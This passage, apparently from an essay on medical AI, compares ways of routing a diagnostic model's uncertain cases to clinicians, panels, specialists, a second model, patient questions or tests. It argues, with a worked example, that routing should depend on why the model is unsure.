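| One clinician | Anything she learns by seeing the patient | Minutes of her time | Minutes to hours | The clinician |
| Panel | Independent readings, often of the same record | Several clinicians' time | Until enough members have answered | Unclear unless one member signs |
| Specialist | Experience with this kind of case | Scarce time | Up to weeks | The specialist |
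| Second model | Little, unless it has other data or sources | Very low | Seconds to minutes | Whoever chose it and set its threshold |
| Question for the patient | A fact missing from the record | Very low | Minutes, if the patient can answer | Whoever acts on the reply |
| Test | A new measurement | A few dollars to thousands, sometimes with a risk of injury | Minutes to days | Whoever acts on the result |

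A single confidence score isn't enough to choose between a clinician, a panel, another model and a test, because it doesn't indicate why the original model is unsure. If the model is unsure because the patient's record lacks a blood test, the patient needs that test. A faint shadow that competent radiologists read differently is better sent to a panel, and a suspected rare disease is better sent to a specialist. In an emergency, the best recipient may be whoever can answer within ten minutes.

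Sorting cases by why the model is unsure could help more than adding people. Suppose 80 of the 200 unsure cases depend on a fact that a 90% accurate test would supply, and the model is right on 66% of those 80 without the test. Testing those 80 patients and leaving the other 120 to the model would give about 19 more right answers, compared with four or five from 1,000 readings by panels of five clinicians.
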